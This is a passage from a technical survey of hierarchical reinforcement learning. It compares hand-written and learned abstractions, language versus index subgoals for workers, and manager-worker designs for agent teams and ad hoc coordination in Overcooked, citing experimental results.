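Agents trained with this method completed over 90% of tasks in mazes harder than the training ones, and 60% of tasks with colours that had not appeared in training. The gap is possibly because a harder maze mostly makes the plan longer, with each step still resembling something the worker has practised, whereas an unfamiliar colour may change the worker's input.

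One baseline was HIGL, from *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and Shin, 2021). HIGL selects landmarks from the places an agent visits in training, some because they are far apart and so cover the area, and others because they are novel. It then connects nearby landmarks into a graph, finds the shortest path to the goal, and trains the manager to set subgoals in the direction of the first landmark on that path. In a new maze, a landmark from the old maze may be behind a wall.

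HIGL did poorly in Jewett and Saisubramanian's zero-shot tests, where its landmarks stayed fixed. This looks like the moved-pot problem on a larger scale, but it is weak evidence that the fixed landmarks caused the failure, because HIGL also failed on most of the tasks it had trained on. An agent that can't solve the original maze will probably fail in a harder one, whether or not its landmarks change.

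HIGL selects its own landmarks, but they are points in a space that people defined in advance, such as the agent's two coordinates in a maze, so its interface isn't purely learned either. The planner in Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping has to know which parts of the new maze connect, and it gets this information from the expert's model, which a set of old landmarks couldn't replace. A cleaner experiment would keep the same planner and worker throughout and vary only whether φ is written by a person or learned, and whether it is frozen or recomputed.

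### When the expert's map is wrong or too coarse

Jewett and Saisubramanian tried two abstractions, one made of grid cells and one made of rooms. Rooms take less work to specify but guide the worker less. While the agent stays inside one abstract state, V̄ doesn't change and the added term is the same small penalty whichever way the agent moves, so in a large room the worker has to find the exit largely by itself.

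A coarse abstraction can also imply routes that don't exist. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (Roderick, Grimm and Tellex, 2018) describes a room A with doors to rooms B and C and an impassable wall between the two doors. A manager that receives only the agent's current room would wrongly treat C as reachable from B through A. The abstraction isn't Markovian, because what can happen next in A depends on which door the agent came in by. Once the designer notices the wall, they can fix this by splitting A into two abstract states, one for each side.

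Their own system has a designer-written function that turns each game screen into a short description: the agent's room and sector, the number of keys it has, and which keys and doors remain. The manager plans with these descriptions, and the worker learns from the pixels. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent found six of the 24 rooms, which were all it could reach without passing timed traps. These traps include bridges over lava that appear and disappear, and the description had no convenient way to express when to cross. Random exploration never got the agent past them, so it never discovered what was on the other side. An agent rewarded for novelty found 15 rooms.

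The human-readable abstraction helped more when Roderick and colleagues gave the agent a single life, so that it had to collect a key and walk back to the door. Their agent left the first room and found five more, while the two agents it was compared with never left the first room. Roderick and colleagues ran each of their own experiments only once, and none tested a trained agent in altered rooms.

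### Who writes the abstraction?

Roderick and colleagues call the hand-written function the main drawback of their approach. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) makes a similar criticism, describing expert-made abstractions as costly, slow and impossible to scale. It uses language models to write them instead, from a detailed planning problem and a sentence about the abstraction's purpose. Software checks the resulting plans, and human experts evaluate the output.

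Other systems learn the abstraction from experience. TheoryCoder, a planning agent from 2025, needed a person to devise and code suitable concepts for every new domain. Its successor in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) learns these concepts itself and solves complex versions of tasks that the baselines fail to solve. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the case where both the reward machine and its labelling function are unknown.

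Learned abstractions can also pass zero-shot tests. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes AgentOWL, an agent that learns options together with an abstract model of what they do. In one test, the agent started from an unfamiliar place in the Atari game Private Eye and was given one new option, which led back to the usual start. With no further training, it reached every goal it had previously mastered in all 100 test episodes by planning to use the new option before the old ones. The paper also reports a zero-shot test on an unseen layout in a block-stacking task. These results fit the moved-pot example, in which an index works as well as a sentence if the system connects it to the new situation.

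Some tasks are hard to divide because nobody has thought of the best way to do them. A robot can clear a tower of blocks by unstacking them one at a time with the usual pick, place and move skills, but Liu, Li and Eysenbach (2025) point out in *SLAP* that a clever child would just knock the tower over. Their system starts from human-written skills and abstract states, then uses reinforcement learning to look for shortcuts between those states. It found slapping, wiggling and wiping movements that its designers had not programmed, and cut plan length by over 50% in four simulated environments.

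SLAP still uses the human-written relations to transfer what it has learned. It trains each shortcut on only the objects involved and records which relations the shortcut changes. If a new task needs the same changes with different blocks, SLAP substitutes the new objects and reuses the learned shortcut. This let it handle tasks with new objects and with more or fewer objects than in training.

### Human rules that disappear after training

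*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) describes H²RL, which uses human knowledge only in the first stage of training. In that stage, a manager made of logical rules chooses among workers that can already perform particular subtasks. In Donkey Kong, for example, the manager has three rules: climb if nothing is nearby, use the hammer if there is one on this level, and jump if a barrel is close. A neural network trains alongside this manager and shares control with it. Ye and colleagues then remove the rules and the workers, and the network continues to train on the game alone, so the finished agent is a flat policy.

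The early guidance made a large difference in games where easy points distract agents from the goal. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top, but standard agents stay in a corner and punch enemies, and none of the three ever reached the second floor. After the logical stage, two of the three methods reached the fourth floor every time, and the third did so in half its runs. The rule-based manager on its own succeeded 30% of the time, so the networks did better than the rules that had guided them. In Donkey Kong, the fully trained agent averaged about 217,000 points, compared with 4,500 for its standard counterpart, although its scores varied enormously.

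Ye and colleagues ran these evaluations in the standard games, so the scores show that human-written subtasks helped the agent learn but don't measure how it copes with change. The finished agent also has no message that someone could reconnect to a rearranged level. If a ladder moves, the agent's response depends entirely on what the network learned in training. A person can still read the original rules, but those rules may no longer describe what the agent does.

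Bad rules are also a greater danger in H²RL than in Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping, because H²RL does not guarantee that the influence of a poor abstraction cancels out when policies are compared. Ye and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can leave an agent rigidly following a flawed course, which may be difficult to override with later training.

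## Does putting subgoals into language help a worker follow new ones?

Sometimes the manager has to ask for something it never asked for in training. If messages are index numbers, the worker has no way to guess what an unused number means. But a new sentence can be made of familiar words. For example, a worker that has practised "put the red ball behind the green ball" and "put the blue ball behind the cyan ball" already knows every word of "put the blue ball behind the green ball". Researchers call language compositional because the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine.

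In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested whether putting subgoals into language helps a worker follow new ones. Their system is called Hierarchical Abstraction with Language (HAL).

### Hierarchical Abstraction with Language

HAL's standard environment is a simulated table with five coloured balls. At each step the worker pushes one ball in one of eight directions, so it has 40 possible actions. A program writes each instruction as a question about how the balls are arranged, and the worker has to move them so that the answer is yes. One example is "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?"

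A checking function Ψ(s, g) equals 1 if arrangement s satisfies instruction g, and 0 if it doesn't. The worker's reward for a push that changes s into s′ is

r = 1 if Ψ(s, g) = 0 and Ψ(s′, g) = 1, and r = 0 otherwise

The worker gets no reward for partly satisfying a sentence, because there is no good measure of how close the balls on the table are to satisfying it. HIRO, by contrast, can reward its ant for getting closer to a target position. But one sentence covers a huge number of arrangements, since it leaves open where the other three balls are.

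With a reward this rare, an untrained worker would learn almost nothing from its first attempts. Jiang and colleagues solve this with hindsight instruction relabelling. Suppose the instruction is to put the red ball to the right of the purple one, but the worker knocks the cyan ball behind the green one. The agent stores that push with the original instruction and a reward of 0. It then stores the push again with a reward of 1 and the instruction that the push happened to fulfil, which is to put the cyan ball behind the green one. A program supplies this second instruction by listing the statements that have just become true.

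The agent also relabels earlier pushes with instructions that came true later in the episode, discounting the reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. A push three steps before the success earns about 0.73 of the full reward. HAL relabels to turn failures into examples of success, and its worker learned much less without relabeling. HIRO also relabels its goals, but to keep old data accurate as the worker changes.

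Jiang and colleagues then trained the manager, which chooses from a fixed list of 80 instructions, or 240 in a more varied environment with cubes and cylinders, and gives the worker five steps to act on each choice. The manager receives a reward only when the whole arrangement on the table is correct, which in one task means satisfying ten relations at once. HAL solved all three tasks on the standard table using the same worker. A flat agent solved two of them when given the balls' positions and none when given images.

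HIRO and option-critic, the two hierarchical baselines, didn't learn a reasonable policy for any of the three tasks. Their failure is weak evidence about the effect of language, because neither received the instructions or the checking function used to train HAL's worker.

The manager treats the 80 instructions as unrelated options and doesn't use the structure of the sentences. Any advantage from compositionality therefore has to come from the worker.

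### The same instructions in four formats

To look for that advantage, Jiang and colleagues trained the worker without a manager on 600 instructions and their paraphrases. They compared four ways of presenting an instruction:

- In the sentence format, a recurrent network reads the words in order.
- A one-hot label gives each instruction its own position in a long list of zeros and ones, so no two labels have anything in common.
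- A bag of words counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order.
- The lossless code is a vector from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a sentence and then reproduce it. It reproduced every sentence perfectly, so the code contains all the information in the words.

When there were few labels, one-hot labels worked at least as well as sentences. Jiang and colleagues then gave each of the 600 instructions up to 20 labels, much as one request can have many phrasings. The worker using one-hot labels had to learn each one separately, and its performance fell sharply. The worker given sentences improved when it received more phrasings. The bag-of-words worker learned faster at first but levelled off at about eight completed instructions per 100-step episode, well below the worker given sentences. Without word order, it can't tell which ball should go behind the other when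 an instruction mentions a red one and a blue one.

The most informative test used instructions that the worker had never received. In one version, the worker trained on a random 70% of the instructions and was tested on the rest. In the other, every test instruction had the word "red" in its first half, and no training instruction did. Scores are the number of instructions completed per episode.

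| Worker's input | Random split, training | Random split, new | "Red" withheld, training | "Red" withheld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Lossless code | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random actions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

On the random split, the worker given sentences followed new instructions as well as it followed old ones. When the new instructions used "red" in an unfamiliar position, it lost about 60% of its score. The worker given the lossless code lost 90% and did only slightly better than random actions.

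Both workers had the same information and the same kind of reward, so the difference must come from how the information was arranged. The experiment is still useful because it keeps the information the same, while most comparisons between language and another interface also change what the worker is told.

The comparison is not a fair test of language against learned codes in general, though. The network that read the sentences was trained together with the worker and could adapt to the task of pushing balls, while the autoencoder was trained only to reproduce sentences. A code trained for the task might have done much better. The code's worker also did poorly on instructions it had practised, completing 7.54 against the language worker's 20.09, so its low score on new ones partly reflects how little it had learned. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their "non-compositional" code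 may still be compositional to some degree.

The 60% loss also deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the sentence worker already knew "red" from the second half of other instructions. It only had to use the word in the first half, which people do without noticing. The balls and the table stayed the same, so the test doesn't show how either worker would perform in a changed environment.

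### Two-word commands and human sentences

A language interface can generalise well for reasons that have little to do with language, as an earlier system shows. *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Xiong and Socher, 2017) uses two-word commands, each naming a skill and a colour. Four skills ("find", "get", "put" and "stack") and six block colours make 24 tasks in a Minecraft room. Each level of the hierarchy can send a command to the level below or act directly. To stack two blue blocks, for example, the top level might send "get blue", "find blue" and "put blue", and a person can read the plan as it unfolds.

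Shu and colleagues first trained the agent to get a block in a room that contained only that block. When they added other blocks as distractions, the hierarchical agent still succeeded 94% of the time, while a flat policy's success rate fell to 29%. The hierarchical agent could use "find blue", a skill that already distinguished colours. When they removed the wall between two rooms, success at finding a block fell from 99.5% to 72.3% for the hierarchy and from 98.0% to 51.5% for the flat policy. They attribute this difference mainly to the upper level repeating a command until the lower level completed it.

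An upper level could repeat the index 7 as easily as "find blue", and Shu and colleagues didn't test an interface without words. Jiang and colleagues argue that instructions like these are too uniform for language to have any advantage over one-hot labels. This fits their finding that labels work well when there are few of them.

*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) tests instructions written by people in the strategy game MiniRTS. Pairs of people played 5,392 games against a computer opponent, with one person writing instructions and the other moving the units. The games produced 76,045 instructions, about 50,700 of them different, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine". Hu and colleagues then trained a manager to imitate the instruction writers and a worker to imitate their partners.

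The experiments used the same manager throughout and varied how the worker read the instructions. The opponent was a flat policy that imitated human actions directly. When this flat policy plays a copy of itself, each side wins about 41% of the games and the rest are draws.

| Worker's input | Games won against the flat policy |
|---|---|
| One-hot label | 49.6% |
| Bag of words | 54.2% |
| Words in order | 57.9% |

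Even one-hot labels helped, so part of the gain comes from having a manager at all. Having the worker read the words in order added another eight percentage points. The comparison put labels at a disadvantage, because most instructions in this dataset are rare and all rare instructions shared a single "unknown" label. But this is a real limitation of labels when people can phrase instructions as they like.

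Language also helped this manager, though it did not help HAL's. When the number of available instructions rose from 50 to 500, a manager that read the words, and so could use the relationships between instructions, improved its win rate from 47.8% to 57.9%. The win rate of a manager that treated instructions as unrelated labels fell slightly, from 44.6% to 43.1%.

The agents played on new, randomly generated maps, but the manager chose from the 500 most common instructions in the human games, so the win rates don't measure how well the worker follows an instruction it has never seen. They show that a worker learns familiar instructions better if it can share what it learns between them. Hu and colleagues also noticed that the worker sometimes acted without any instruction, and that the manager sometimes gave impossible instructions, such as attacking with a unit it didn't have.

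### Learning from a few labelled examples

Collecting 76,000 instructions is expensive. Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) showed in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* that a system can work with far fewer. They used ALFRED, a simulated household with demonstrations of tasks such as heating an apple, and kept the written instructions for only about 2,000 of 21,000 demonstrations.

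Their method repeats three steps. First, it cuts each demonstration into subtasks. If a demonstration has five actions and the instructions "find the knife" and "slice the tomato", there are four places to cut, and the method picks the one that makes the recorded actions most probable for the current worker. Second, a separate network proposes a sentence for each piece of the demonstrations that have no instructions. Third, the manager and worker train as if these cuts and sentences were correct. The method then finds better cuts in the next round because the worker has improved.

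The system reproduced the demonstrated actions in 56% of subtasks with 10% of the instructions, and in 58% with all of them. The figure was 52% without the sentences invented to fill in missing labels, and 49% without first training the networks on ordinary text. This suggests that general knowledge of language contributed more than the method for filling in labels.

A manager can write reasonable plans for new tasks before the worker can carry them out. The manager in Sharma and colleagues' system could plan for objects that weren't in the dataset. When asked to clean and cool a carrot, it produced a sensible series of steps involving a sink and a fridge. When asked to clean and then slice a bowl, it planned to slice the bowl. These were only written plans, and Sharma and colleagues say that carrying them out would need further work on the worker. Even on ordinary tasks, the system never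 completed a whole task until they added a separate navigation module, which raised the success rate to 16.1%.

Readable subgoals also let a person correct the manager, whether or not the worker generalises. *Interactive Hierarchical Guidance using Language* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a grid of locked rooms, where a person could replace the manager's instruction when it was wrong. In a four-room task, the manager needed about six corrections per episode when it learned from 50 demonstrations, and one every two episodes when it learned from 1,000.

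### Language models as managers

Since at least 2022, researchers have also used language models pretrained on large amounts of text as managers. Most of these systems relied on skills that experts defined in advance. In *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a language model with 7 billion parameters manages a worker network with 2 million in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The manager chooses mostly from goals that the worker can probably achieve, and successful sequences become single skills that the manager can call later.

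Carta and colleagues compared HERAKLES with FuN, the feudal system whose goals are directions in a learned space, on goals neither had trained on. HERAKLES collected four pieces of wood in 91% of attempts and FuN in 8%. FuN did fine when the only change was a synonym, such as "acquire wood" for "collect wood". On "make wood sword", which needs the same preparation as a pickaxe the agents had learned to make, HERAKLES succeeded in 40% of attempts and FuN in none, although HERAKLES's result varied widely between runs.

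The large gap between the two systems can't be credited to language alone, because they differ in almost everything, including whether the manager is a pretrained language model. Collecting four pieces of wood also requires nothing new from the worker, because the manager can send "collect wood" four times. As a control, POAD has the same language model choose primitive actions with no worker below it. It succeeded at collecting four pieces 7% of the time, so knowing the language wasn't enough without skills to call on.

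A more direct test of compositionality comes from Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has to pick up objects that fit descriptions such as "a red object that is not a ball". It first learns nine value functions, one for each colour and shape, which estimate how good it is to pick up a given object. A language model then translates the sentence into a logical expression, and simple arithmetic combines the value functions:

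- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values.
- "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Not A" takes the highest possible value plus the lowest possible value, minus A.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1. A red ball scores 1 for "red" and 1 for "ball", so it scores 0 for "not a ball". Its score for "red and not a ball" is the smaller of the two values, 0. A red key scores 1 on both, so the agent can pick up the key without ever having practised that combination.

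On 162 such tasks, the agent succeeded 92% of the time, while a standard agent with the same amount of experience succeeded 80% of the time. The standard agent received the same sentences, but it lacked a worker whose skills could combine the way the words do. Cohen and colleagues argue that the structure of language can't be used effectively without such skills. The language model wasn't told which value function stood for "red". It was given only names like "Symbol_0" and found by trial and error which expressions succeeded, so combining the skills doesn't depend on labels that people can read.

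Logical notation can provide the same structure without natural language. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) returns to the idea of relabelling failed attempts as successes at different goals, but writes each goal as a set of logical statements. Agents learned general policies for large planning problems when the relabelled goals were parts of the original goal, because these goals progressed naturally from easy to hard.

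Structured goals still help agents handle new combinations, as Jiang and colleagues found, but it is less clear whether the words themselves help. None of these newer experiments repeats the 2019 comparison by giving two workers the same information in different formats, and a pretrained manager's outside knowledge makes the effect of the interface hard to isolate. RT-H, a robot system that uses phrases such as "move arm forward", comes closer because its developers also tried one-hot labels.

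Some designs use language only for the overall task. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) turns a person's instruction into a series of latent subgoals. Its agent succeeded 84% of the time in an environment with hazards to avoid, compared with 30% for an agent that imitated demonstrations. Other designs also write the subgoals in text. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model decides at each turn whether to keep its current written subgoal or write a new one, and the same model can then choose the action. Such a worker has seen nearly every word before training begins, but new combinations of familiar words remain difficult. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the open challenge for agents that follow language goals, and cites a 2025 result in which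 leading language models achieved only about 75% coverage when they had to combine familiar elements under set constraints.

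## How do teams of agents use a layer of subtasks or strategies?

In a team, each agent's results depend on what its teammates do. While the teammates are still learning, their behaviour keeps changing, so what an agent learns about them soon goes out of date. The number of joint choices also grows quickly with team size. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 combinations at every timestep, and five have 7,776. A layer of subtasks helps with both problems because the agents can coordinate a few longer-lasting choices instead of every movement.

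Researchers have built this layer either by having one manager direct several workers or by giving each agent its own manager and worker.

### One manager and several workers

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extends the feudal scheme that Dayan developed with Hinton. Only the manager receives the task's reward. Its messages determine the workers' rewards through a rule that the designers fixed in advance. For example, if a message stands for the red landmark, the worker receives a higher reward the closer it gets to it.

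In Ahilan and Dayan's main test, a manager that can't move observes which coloured landmark each worker should reach, and sends messages to the workers, which can't observe their targets. Ahilan and Dayan trained the workers first, while the untrained manager sent more or less random messages. The workers could therefore already follow the manager's instructions when it started learning.

The table below compares this team with MADDPG, a method in which all the agents share the task's reward and use one another's observations and actions during training. Scores are based on distance from the target, so numbers closer to zero are better. The last column is for workers that simply go to the middle of the landmarks.

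| Workers | Landmarks | Feudal team | MADDPG | Going to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −18.95 |

The feudal team and MADDPG did equally well on the smallest problem, but only the feudal team coped with larger ones. Part of this advantage comes from the feudal team's designers, who had already decided what each message meant, while MADDPG's agents had to invent a code and learn to read it. Because MADDPG had neither a hierarchy nor a given vocabulary, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

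Holding each message for several timesteps was also essential. With 12 landmarks, the feudal team normally kept a message for eight timesteps in a 25-timestep episode. When the manager could change its message at every timestep, the team did only about as well as MADDPG.

A second task required three workers to cover three green landmarks and ignore three blue ones. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG. When one worker was faster than the others and one target was farther away, the manager sent the fast worker to the far target every time.

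### A manager and a worker in every agent

Tang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Abstraction*, gave each agent its own manager and worker. They tested three versions, which differ in what the managers share:

- In the independent version, h-IL, each manager learns from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment.
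- In the communicating version, h-Comm, each manager also receives the average of the other managers' hidden states, the numbers inside their networks. It needs these during play as well as in training.
- In the Qmix version, h-Qmix, a separate network combines the value that each manager gives its chosen subgoal into one value for the team. The managers need this network only in training.

h-Qmix combines the agents' values as Q_tot = M(Q₁, …, Q_N), with ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Each manager can then pick the subgoal it values most, and the resulting combination also has the highest team value.

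Tang and colleagues tried all three versions in a basketball video game, where three defenders face an attacking team controlled by the game. People wrote the six subgoals, each of which is to run to or closely defend one of the three attackers. The workers share one set of network parameters, so the other defenders can use what one learns about guarding an attacker.

| Defenders | What the managers share | Attackers' missed shots | Blocked shots |
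|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policies | No managers | 25% | 2% |
| Trained workers, random managers | Nothing | 43% | 16% |
| h-IL | Nothing | 50% | 27% |
| h-Comm | Hidden states | 55% | 34% |
| h-Qmix | A team value, in training only | 55% | 30% |

Most of the improvement came from the workers. Even when the managers chose subgoals at random, the attackers' miss rate was 18 percentage points higher than against flat policies, and training the managers in h-IL raised it by another seven points. The workers were rewarded for standing in front of their attacker at the right distance and angle, while the flat agents learned only from whether the attackers scored. So a large part of the result came from people's knowledge of good defending, which shaped both the subgoals and the rewards.

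Sharing information between managers added another five points and changed how the team played. The h-Comm defenders often switched attackers and defended together, which blocked more shots but sometimes left an attacker free, while the h-Qmix defenders usually guarded one attacker each.

h-Comm's managers exchange hidden states that people can't interpret, although the resulting subgoals have readable names. Managers can also share the names directly. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a new manager for HA², the Overcooked agent with named subtasks. During training, this manager received its teammate's current subtask along with its own observation.

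### Roles that a team learns for itself

Other teams learn how to divide the work. In Wang, Gupta and colleagues' *RODE* (2020), a network first learns to predict the effects of each action, and the system groups actions with similar effects. Each group becomes a role, such as attacking one type of enemy in the strategy game StarCraft II. Every few timesteps, a manager shared by all the agents gives each one a role, which limits the actions it can take. RODE did better than its baselines on 10 of 14 maps, including all nine harder ones, and its policies could be transferred to teams three times as large. A person can list the actions in a role, so these learned abstractions are partly readable. In *LDSA* (2022), Yang, Zhao and colleagues object that some actions, such as moving, are needed in every role. In their system, a subtask is a learned vector, and each agent picks the one that best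 matches its history of observations and actions. Training pushes the vectors apart and discourages agents from switching subtasks too often. LDSA also learned better than its baselines, but its vectors have no meaning fixed in advance.

### Planners that hand out subtasks

A planner or a language model can also replace the manager. In *Generative World Models of Tasks*, Hill (2025) argues that this is useful in robot football, where a team has to win the ball, pass it and shoot before it earns any reward. Agents that explore at random almost never complete that sequence.

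Hill's main example is HS-MARL, a 2024 system in which a symbolic planner divides "score a goal" into getting the ball, moving to a shooting position and taking the shot. A controller assigns these subtasks to agents that have learned to carry them out. According to Hill, the system performed significantly better and learned from less experience. A person can also read the team's strategy from the plan. Hill proposes that language models write such subtasks and that designers gradually remove them as the agents learn, much as H²RL removes its logical rules.

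According to *Multi-Agent Embodied AI* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a manager trained by reinforcement learning needs rewards from the environment to learn which skills to use, whereas a language model writes a plan straight away from the goal and a list of the available skills.

Some recent teams have no learned workers. In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026), language models at the upper levels divide a request into subtasks and pass them as text to the models below, although language models can also exchange latent vectors. The models at the lowest level translate their subtasks into a formal planning language, and a conventional planner works out the robots' actions.

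### Working with a stranger

The members of the learned teams above trained together, so they could get used to one another's habits. Agents in ad hoc teams lack this advantage. Carroll and colleagues explain why a new partner in a cooperative game is a bigger problem than a new opponent in a competitive one. In their competitive example, an agent that expects 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, an agent that chooses a plan worth 8 points with a perfect partner gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

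Even very simple habits can cause trouble. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes Overcooked agents that learned by playing with copies of themselves and used only one of the pots. With a human partner, such an agent may stand waiting for soup from that pot while the person fills another.

One of the two standard ways to train an agent for unfamiliar partners is behavioural cloning play, or BCP, in which the agent practises with an imitation of a human player. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half and trained an imitator on each half. The agent practised with one imitator and was tested with the other, known as the human proxy, which stood in for a person. With the proxy, BCP agents did much better than agents trained with copies of themselves.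 The pattern was similar but weaker with real people.

Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains an agent to cooperate with people without using recordings of human play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. This gave them 96 partners, from beginners to experts. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to play well with all of them.

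When the new agent trained with partners from all three stages of training, including beginners, it and the human proxy delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it trained only with fully trained partners. In a study with 114 people, FCP agents scored higher than BCP agents, and the participants preferred playing with them. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complicated games may need an unrealistically large number of partners.

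### Hierarchical Population Training

BCP and FCP specify who an agent trains with, and both originally produced flat policies. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023) introduced Hierarchical Population Training (HiPT), which uses partners like FCP's but divides the agent into a manager and a worker. The manager's message z is the index of a strategy that should suit a particular kind of partner. The manager keeps each choice for a random 20 to 40 timesteps, so it chooses 10 to 20 times in a 400-step game.

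Loo and colleagues trained 16 partners and saved each one at three skill levels, as in FCP. They also rewarded the partners for playing differently from one another. At the start of each practice game, the system picks a partner at random. The agent isn't told which partner it has, so the manager has to choose a strategy based on what happens in the kitchen.

Without further pressure, the worker could ignore the index. HiPT therefore gives the manager an influence reward:

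r_inf = D_KL[π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s)], where π̄(a | s) = Σ_z′ μ(z′ | s) π(a | s, z′)

Here π(a | s, z) is the worker's behaviour under the chosen index, and π̄ is its average behaviour over the indices, weighted by the manager's probability of choosing each. D_KL measures how much the two differ, and is zero if they are the same.

Suppose index 1 sends the cook left, index 2 sends it right, and the manager is equally likely to choose either. The average behaviour is then half left and half right, and the influence reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both indices send the cook left, the reward is zero. It is also zero if the manager always chooses index 1, because the average is the same as index 1's behaviour. The reward therefore discourages the kind of collapse seen in option-critic.

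The manager's total reward for a choice that lasts p timesteps is

r_m = (1/p) Σ (r + w · r_inf)

where r is the reward from the game. The weight w starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to 1 during training, so the manager at first learns mainly to choose indices that make a difference. The worker receives only the reward from the game.

This reward makes the index matter but does not fix what each number means, so swapping 2 and 3 in both the manager and the worker would leave the agent's play unchanged. Loo and colleagues suggest the index could eventually help explain the agent's behaviour or identify a partner's style, but they leave this to future work.

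Loo and colleagues chose the number of strategies themselves, using four in most kitchens and five or six where the partners had more distinct styles. The next table shows average scores with new partners that had trained with copies of themselves. The FCP agent in the table had the same training partners as HiPT.

| Kitchen | Number of strategies | FCP | HiPT | HiPT without influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
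| Cramped Room | 4 | 172.5 | 174.7 | 174.6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 4 | 256.7 | 266.9 | 255.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 4 | 116.6 | 128.5 | 106.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 5 | 69.4 | 75.6 | 80.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 6 | 65.6 | 106.5 | 55.0 |
| Average | | 136.2 | 150.4 | 134.4 |

HiPT did better than FCP in every kitchen, with by far the largest gain in Counter Circuit. Without the influence reward, its average was slightly below FCP's. The order was the same with the human proxy, where the averages were 134 for HiPT, 123 for FCP and 116 for HiPT without the influence reward. So dividing the agent into two levels improved on a flat policy only when the strategies also differed from one another.

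HiPT's training also used some human knowledge of the task. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the agent earned 3 points for picking up an onion or putting one in a pot, and lost 20 when its partner delivered a soup. Loo and colleagues found that this scoring encouraged the agent to learn all the subtasks.

In a later test with 72 people, HiPT scored an average of 19 points more per game than FCP, about one extra soup, and 64 points more than BCP. The participants also preferred it to both. This is good evidence that a learned index can help an agent adapt to unfamiliar people.

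But all of these tests took place in the five kitchens used for training, so they don't show whether the strategies would still work if the layout changed even slightly. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also point out that HiPT had not been shown to handle altered layouts. Their own agent, HA², scored higher than HiPT when they compared published results.

In more recent tests of ad hoc teaming, agents must do more than choose a suitable strategy. *OvercookedV2* (2025) includes kitchens where one cook has information that the other lacks. In some of them, the pair has to develop a way of communicating during the game, and their only feedback is successful deliveries.

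In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models such as GPT-6 Astra write the agent's policy as a program for Overcooked and the cooperative card games Hanabi and Yokai. The tests include new Overcooked layouts. A person can read such a program, but it replaces the learned worker, so the results don't show whether a learned worker performs better with a named subtask or with an index.

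## Does a shared list of subtasks help with new teammates and altered layouts?

HA² (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents) is the Overcooked agent whose manager chooses from a list of named subtasks. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested it with new teammates, as Loo and colleagues had done with HiPT, and also in altered kitchens. It beat flat policies in both tests, by a factor of more than ten in the altered kitchens. It is harder to tell how much of this came from using subtasks that people recognise, because the named subtasks also had several other advantages.

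### The list, the worker and the manager

In Overcooked, a cook can pick up, put down or serve something only through the "interact" action. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues made their list by writing down every possible result of that action. There are eleven, and they divide neatly according to what the cook is holding:

| The cook is holding | Possible subtasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up an onion from the dispenser or a counter; pick up a dish from the dispenser or a counter; pick up soup from a counter |
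| An onion | Place it in a pot; place it on a counter |
| A dish | Get soup from a pot; place the dish on a counter |
| Soup | Serve it; place it on a counter |

A twelfth subtask, "unknown", covers everything else. The list comes from the rules of the game, so its match with how people divide the work is a reasonable assumption.

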